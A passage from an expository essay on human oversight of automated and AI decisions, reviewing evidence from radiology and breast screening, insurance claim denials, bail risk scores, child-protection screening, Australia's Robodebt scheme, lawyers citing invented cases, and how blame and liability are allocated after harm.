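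Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made both comparisons with 227 professional radiologists. Each radiologist read some chest X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's estimated probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the experiment in which people judged whether statements were true.

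The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but left their average accuracy about the same, so most would have done better by simply following the AI. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

The average combines two opposite effects: the AI's predictions helped when it was confident that disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a faint shadow might double a radiologist's odds of disease, raising her estimate from 50% to 67%. If the AI is reacting to the same shadow and she treats its prediction as independent evidence, she doubles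 the odds again and her estimate rises to 80%, although she has learned nothing new.

Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. Full liability for doctors is efficient in Chopard and Musy's model, but it would probably not stop radiologists who make these mistakes in good faith.

In this experiment, the best arrangement usually assigned a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. For one common finding, a clouded area of the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. These shares depend on the experiment's 2019 AI and on its radiologists, who had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output. With a better AI, fewer cases would probably be worth sending to a person, while practice might make radiologists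 better at using it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking. Deaths did not change even though each radiologist's monthly caseload nearly doubled, which is reassuring, but many missed clots do not kill the patient. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted almost all of them, so the scrutiny a scan received depended heavily on who read it.

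### When the AI is wrong

Several experiments have planted errors to see whether doctors catch them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined the same 60 cases with and without AI.

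| Readers | AI's mistake | Correct when the AI was right or absent | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| NHS readers | Unmarked cancer | 71% (no AI) | 39% |

The NHS result is smaller in scale but easier to interpret, because it compares readers with and without AI on the same cancers. Dratsch and colleagues did not test radiologists without AI, so their figures don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. Their supposed AI also made far more errors than systems in clinical use.

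Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way.

Experiments with planted errors measure what doctors do when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. A study by Wang and colleagues (2023) shows why both matter. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, which cut errors from 12.8 per 100 scans to 3.6. Bauer cites the study's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI help, but that amounts to only about 1.6 errors per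 100 scans.

Breast screening gives a more direct measure of how many errors a reviewer catches, because a second reader often checks the first. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first readings made by either an AI or a colleague. Across both kinds of first reading, they found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, and dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms. They also rejected 13 correct findings, all made by the AI.

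The radiologists were more suspicious of the AI than of human readers. They had about twice the odds of correcting an equally wrong first reading if it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading. Even so, final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did, because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists removed by being more suspicious. The AI's threshold was set for the experiment and could be stricter in practice.

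Overruling an AI can do good and harm at once. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) reused the records of 45,602 women screened by the NHS and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated, mostly when the AI and the first reader disagreed, though one of the two centres also arbitrated when both recommended recall. This was about as accurate as using two human readers with arbitration, and it cut estimated reading time by 40%.

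If the centres had instead recalled every woman flagged by the AI or the first reader, 11.8% of women without cancer would have been called back. Arbitration cut this to 3.2%, sparing about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. The arbitrators also rejected about 120 correct recalls. The AI had correctly flagged the woman in 93 of these cases, and 80 of those 93 cancers were found only later, either between screenings or at the next round three years later. The arbitrators had some reason for doubt, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that could be checked. Overall, they removed more than 30 false alarms for each correct recall they rejected.

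### Doctors using language models

Language models give a diagnosis and an argument for it, which a doctor may find harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an influential early trial, had 50 physicians work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with it and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians barely benefited from using a model that outperformed them.

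Later results are more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and recent work suggesting larger gains when doctors have training or a workflow designed for collaboration. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the 2024 trial is now more useful as evidence of how doctors use AI advice than of how good that advice is.

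Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. All could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions, and its first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect of the errors. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that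 is wrong half the time is worse than none.

In real clinics, doctors may rely on models less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by doctors who did not, and found them nearly indistinguishable. This is evidence that doctors didn't copy the reports wholesale, though the reports could still have influenced them in ways not visible in the notes.

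Another option is to have the AI check the human. In a 2025 study by Penda Health and OpenAI at 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians made the decisions while a model checked their records and warned them of likely mistakes. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the study did not find a significant difference in patient outcomes. Still, the arrangement resembles automatic emergency braking, which has a better record than asking a driver to supervise the car.

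### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI and doctors can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

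Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with detection rates from an earlier report on the same women. Interval cancers are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, so they include the cancers that screening missed.

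| | AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure. The share of cancers found rose by a statistically significant amount.

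The trial reduced work by sending about 90% of mammograms to a single reader. The rest, where cancer was most likely, went to two readers. As a result, 1,000 mammograms needed about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a cut of 45%. In Norwegian screening records, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

The increase in detection is harder to divide between the second readings and the marks on the images, because radiologists in the AI group had both. In either case, a radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman, and the AI helped by directing human attention, first to the riskiest mammograms and then to the suspicious parts of each one. Directing attention to where errors are likely is also why careful review of only the error-prone tenth of decisions was the cheapest arrangement in the running example.

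MASAI tested one AI in one country, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Large programmes elsewhere also detected more cancers with AI, though they were not randomised. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

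MASAI found that AI improves on screening by two radiologists, but it also had no group screened by AI alone, so it could not test whether a radiologist improves on the AI. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, made that comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to be chance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of NHS records, reports that Google's AI alone found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. In breast screening, a person's main contribution may now be to prevent unnecessary recalls, as the NHS arbitrators did.

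### Whether doctors lose skill

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they seldom use. The best-known evidence on this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI clearly helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients found to have one from 40.4% to 54.8%.

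Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. Sánchez found no other study that measured skill loss directly.

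If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that when the software fails, its doctors will perform as well as they did before they had it. It could test this by having them do some procedures without AI and tracking the results, much as airlines test pilots in simulators. But an unaided colonoscopy is done on a real patient, who would lose the benefit of the AI.

### Insurance claims denied in bulk

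Hospitals and their radiologists usually both want a correct diagnosis, but a health insurer saves money when its reviewer approves a denial, even a wrong one, unless the patient appeals. American insurers can refuse to pay for care they judge medically unnecessary, and many states have long required a doctor to make that judgment.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. A system called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. When a claim did not match, company doctors signed the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, each review costs the insurer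 five cents, far less than the $10 nominal review in the running example. Such a brief review can hardly prevent any errors.

Cigna disputed the account. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it applied mostly to low-cost tests, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Those points limit the harm to an unpaid bill, since the patient has already had the test, but they do not explain what the doctor's signature added. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle what Cigna's doctors had done.

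In a second case, UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families alleged that the company cut off payment based on these estimates, against the advice of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guided care and that its medical directors made the decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed.

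The families also alleged that 90% of appealed denials were reversed. This figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. If so, staff had the authority to overrule the tool, but their employer judged them on how closely they followed it.

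In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but the staff could not separate its effect from that of other policy changes.

### Laws that require a physician to decide

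Several states responded by restricting what software may do.

| Law | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A physician or other qualified professional must decide whether care is necessary, and software must not deny, delay or change it on that ground |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Insurers' reviewers may not use an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse care |
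| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review each denial on grounds of necessity and use independent judgment |

California already had a statute under which only a physician or another competent professional could deny care as unnecessary, so the new law restricts the software more than it changes who signs. Arizona's rule addresses batch signing more directly because it requires individual review, which a doctor who never opens the file has not done. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time per case.

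State laws also don't apply to many patients. Most Americans with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. Private Medicare plans follow federal rules, which since January 2024 have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a suitably qualified professional review a denial before issuing it.

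No published study appears to show that any of these laws changed denial rates. The closest evidence, on the federal rule, comes from KFF, a health policy research group, which found that private Medicare plans refused 6.4% of requests for advance approval in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the rule's first year. The rule did not necessarily cause the increase, since the mix of requests and insurers also changed, but the figures give no sign of a large fall in denials. Patients appealed only about one in nine of the 2024 denials, and insurers reversed roughly 80% of the appealed denials.

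A better test would compare denial rates for the same treatments in states with and without such a law, before and after it took effect, excluding denials for missing paperwork. Even then, denial rates, like override counts, would not show whether doctors were reviewing claims properly. To measure that, a regulator could have independent physicians check a random sample of denied claims against the patients' files and count how many they would have approved.

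## Hiring, public benefits, courts and law offices

Most people who review a machine's advice at a desk seldom find out when they were wrong, so they have little chance to learn when to trust the machine. A doctor who signs a wrongful insurance denial seldom hears of it again. A recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. Pilots and drivers, by contrast, often find out quickly that they have missed an error.

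In hiring, reviewers may not improve on a machine's recommendations even when they have information it lacks. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who overruled its results more often ended up with staff who left sooner. Unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who saw only résumés, these managers could meet the applicants. Their judgment made retention worse, though they may have valued other qualities.

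### People who knew little more than the score

Green's doubts about human oversight draw partly on experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and showed each one descriptions of 25 real American defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. A randomly chosen group also saw a computer's risk score. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether each had been rearrested or failed to appear.

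Participants earned up to $2 extra for accuracy. Each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not.

| | Average accuracy | Law-abiding defendants wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. Answering 50% every time would have earned 0.75, so people working alone showed hardly any skill. In the wider dataset, about 30% of released defendants broke the terms of their release. If the sample was similar, answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than people earned with the score.

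The more confident participants were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their cases. They predicted a higher risk than the score did for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Green and Chen attribute this mainly to facts such as prior convictions, which were already included in the score. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading as independent evidence made a similar mistake.

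Later that year, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several remedies on 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. Asking people to commit to an estimate before seeing the score worked best. Explaining the score also led to better judgments than people made unaided, but telling them the outcome after every case did not reliably help. None of the remedies led people to rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

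These participants were members of the public. In the bail task, race and gender were the only facts they had about a defendant that the score did not use, so they had almost no way to catch its errors. The experiments are good evidence about reviewers in that position, but weaker evidence about professionals who know more.

### Judges and the cover of a recommendation

Judges do know more, but they also have reputations to protect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to test whether an algorithm's advice affects judges by shielding them from blame. After an arrest, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The state already scored defendants from 0 to 24, and officers could tell judges whether the risk was low, moderate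 or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended release without money bail for the low and moderate groups, whose scores were below 14. It didn't change the scoring and recommended nothing for the high-risk group.

In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail if

p × b > D,

where p is the chance that a released defendant will misbehave, b is the blame the judge would face, and D is the expected cost to the judge of keeping someone in jail. If recommendations matter only because they convey the risk, this one should have changed nothing, since judges already had the risk level. If they provide cover, b falls and judges release more people. Suppose p is 20% and D is 1.5. A judge who faces blame of 10 has an expected cost of 2 from release and requires money. If the recommendation halves the blame, the expected cost falls to 1 and the judge doesn't.

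Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using two comparisons. One compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the law. The rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise for high-risk cases.

Albright's other comparison was between defendants just either side of the cut-off score of 14, who posed almost the same risk but got different recommendations. After the law took effect, those just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Some of that gap came from the "moderate" label and from differences in criminal records, so Albright subtracted the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. That left 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% for these borderline cases.

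The law also required discussion of the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

This is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but Albright infers the role of blame rather than observing it. Judges may instead have deferred to the legislature's view of how many people to release, or avoided the small effort of giving a reason for disagreeing. Evidence from elections gives the blame explanation some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and pretrial misconduct barely changed.

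Cover of this kind isn't necessarily harmful. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed one would have behaved, so judges have a reason to be too harsh. A recommendation to release can offset that, though its effect on jail numbers may be small. An American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia (2018) found that reforms built on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. Albright measured the terms of bail, not how many people stayed in jail, so both findings can be right.

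### Child-protection staff who caught errors

The best evidence that desk reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20 that uses official records to predict the risk to the child. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores, often because it wrongly read parts of a family's record as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

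Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators later accepted more than half of the under-scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, which supports the staff's choices.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The software flagged the families it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The recalculated score is an imperfect standard because it sometimes used details that officials had updated after the call, which may make staff look more perceptive than they were.

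*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. The teams could see a similar score for some families but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022.

Children whose families were in the score group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although chance could explain this (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

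The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so they weren't simply following the score. But they chose better, and investigators recorded injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The score summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, which the teams could see. Judging by their notes, they appear to have spent more time on who had custody and what had changed recently.

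Like MASAI, the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the county could not legally allow that. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done by itself, but this estimate depends on modelling, not random assignment.

The four groups of reviewers worked under very different conditions.

| Reviewers | What they knew that the score left out | Time per case | Freedom to disagree |
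|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen's participants (bail) | Race and gender | Under a minute | Complete |
| Kentucky judges | The officer's account of the incident | A few minutes | Had to give a reason |
| Allegheny hotline staff | The call and the correct records | Enough to look up records | Needed approval for the highest scores |
| Colorado teams | The call and colleagues' views | At least 15 minutes for a quarter of reports | Complete |

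Overseers' success probably depends more on useful extra information than on authority alone. Green and Chen's participants could disagree freely with the algorithm, but usually lost accuracy when they did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Liability is an unlikely explanation for the good results in child protection, because staff in neither study were penalized for the errors they missed.

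The Allegheny staff also had the advantage of having learned to read the records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later will do as well. Spatola reports that in his research, people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on them and then missed even obvious errors.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Well-informed reviewers can't prevent harm if they must apply the rule that causes it. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared benefit claims with tax records to find people it had overpaid. The method, known as Robodebt, was not AI. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight.

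A person might earn A$26,000 in six months, then lose the job and claim benefits for the next six. Averaging that income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so a claimant who honestly reported no income while out of work appears to have hidden that amount. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment.

The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by getting pay records from employers. The scheme passed that work to claimants, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. At first, staff still processed the cases, but they too used averages when a claimant sent no records. From 2016, software raised many of the debts, and a person might look at a case only if the claimant got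 in touch or asked for a review. The commission considered the removal of people from the process a key cause of the harm. The earlier stage suggests that putting them back would not have been enough if they had to apply the same averaging rule.

Some compliance officers who examined these debts warned managers that averaging incomes produced false debts. Some members of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The agency accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging other people's incomes. Because it did not appeal, the question didn't reach the tribunal's upper tier, which published its decisions. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

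These reviewers could correct individual debts but had no power over the method. The government had also counted the expected debts as budget savings, so it had a reason not to look closely. It did not concede that such debts were unlawful until November 2019, when a claimant took it to court. A law letting reviewers overrule individual decisions would not have been enough, because someone also needed the duty and the power to suspend the scheme when reviews kept finding the same error. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on users of high-risk systems, but a user that profits from the errors may be slow to recognise them.

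### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers who use AI to write court documents face almost the opposite conditions. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and dates. The lawyer is both user and reviewer, and the court can punish her personally for citing a fake case. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and nearly always shows whether the case exists. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to check. If liability makes users check AI output in any field, it should do so in this one.

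Yet invented citations keep appearing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about them. It listed almost 500 in October 2025 and has since passed 1,000. Many involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose, so the total overstates the number of careless lawyers.

Fines for lawyers are usually a few thousand dollars, although some courts have gone further.

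| American case | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | February 2025 | $3,000 for the lawyer who drafted the document, $1,000 each for two others whose names were on it |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | July 2025 | Three lawyers publicly reprimanded and removed from the case |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | September 2025 | $10,000 for one lawyer |

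The checking rule may explain why such fines don't deter everyone. Suppose checking a document takes $300 of a lawyer's time and exposes every fake, and being caught costs her $5,000. Checking saves her money only if there is more than a 6% chance that the document contains a fake and someone notices. If lost clients and a damaged reputation raise the cost to $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.6%. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* similarly concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers and that a harsher penalty was necessary.

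A larger penalty also does little to deter users who overrate the system. One of the lawyers in *Mata* said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could make up cases. After several years of publicity, few lawyers can still be unaware of this, but many may think that a newer model or a specialised legal product is safe. Checks can also be missed when lawyers share work, because each can assume that a colleague has done them. In *Wadsworth*, the court fined all three lawyers, which gives those who only sign a filing a reason to check it.

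The count could be rising even if lawyers are no more careless than before. If lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents one year and 0.1% contain a fake that someone catches, there will be 100 cases. If they file a million a few years later and the rate has halved, there will be 500. Judges and opponents have also become more suspicious, so they probably catch a larger share of the fakes, and people who find one now know where to report it. The database can't include fakes that nobody noticed, and nobody has a reliable count of how many documents lawyers write with AI.

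Researchers could get a better measure by taking random samples of court documents from successive years and looking up every citation. To test whether penalties work, they could compare documents filed in the same court before and after a well-publicised sanction, using similar courts elsewhere as a control. Both the documents and the cases they cite are usually public, so this would be much easier than checking denied insurance claims against patients' files.

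## Who is blamed and who pays after harm

Courts publicly named and fined the lawyers who filed invented cases, so the same people bore the disgrace and the cost. For most reviewers, the disgrace and the cost fall on different people. Public blame is what the press, colleagues and customers think of someone. Legal fault is a finding by a court or regulator that a party broke a duty. The final cost falls on whoever has lost money after settlements, insurance payments and claims between firms.

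The wrongful arrest in Detroit shows that blame, legal fault and payment can be separate. The police department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, so much of the blame fell on individuals. No court found anyone at fault, because the case settled. The city paid the arrested man, Robert Williams, $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people solely because of a face match. He had not sued the companies that made the system, and they paid nothing.

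### Employers usually pay

Most legal systems have a rule called vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. In principle, the employer can sometimes claim the money back from the employee. Britain's highest court allowed this in 1957, in *Lister v Romford Ice*, after a lorry driver ran over a colleague who was also his father. The ruling was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or misbehaved deliberately.

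Employees, such as police officers, tend to pay little of the compensation for harm they cause. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, examined civil rights cases against officers in 44 large American jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011. Victims recovered more than $730 million, and the officers personally paid about 0.02% of it.

An employer can't take on every penalty for its workers. The operator in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe received the criminal sentence herself, and a doctor or lawyer can lose their licence. A contract reviewer may also lack an employer's protection. For an ordinary employee, though, the main risks are dismissal and a damaged reputation.

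Making the employer liable encourages precaution only if victims can enforce that liability. If they can't, the employer can discipline a reviewer, declare the matter closed, and keep the caseload that caused the error.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

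One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident, but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

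In the other case, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators cited problems with training and with the plane's feedback to the crew, as well as the pilots' errors, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

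Elish also identifies the way regulators certify autopilots as a cause. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so only the pilot can be faulted. An oversight mandate could have the same effect if regulators check only that a reviewer was able to intervene.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Plaintiffs and reporters blamed the manufacturer's software, not the technicians. Elish points out that the public didn't hear of the accidents for nearly two years, and by then investigators had traced the fault. The technicians also could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. This suggests that people more readily blame an operator who seems to have had a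 chance to intervene, and oversight laws give every reviewer at least the appearance of that chance.

These cases can't show how often blame is misplaced, because Elish chose famous accidents, and in both of her main ones the operators did make serious mistakes. She writes that her subject is mostly American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Often, someone other than the operators paid for the harm. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, which came from the plant's owner, its customers, insurers, other utilities and governments. The reactor's maker settled the owner's lawsuit by giving it discounts worth up to $37 million. Under an international treaty, airlines owe compensation to passengers' families regardless of which pilot made the mistake. Boeing paid most of the money after the 737 MAX crashes, despite early attempts to blame the pilots.

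### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea under controlled conditions in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a primary driver drove and a secondary driver monitored. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the most important cases, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100.

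| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 786 online | 16.9 |
| 2. Short description | 382 online | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one person or five | 389 online | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper article | 375 online | 10.7 |
| 5. Realistic newspaper article | 2,000, representative of the US | 2.6 |

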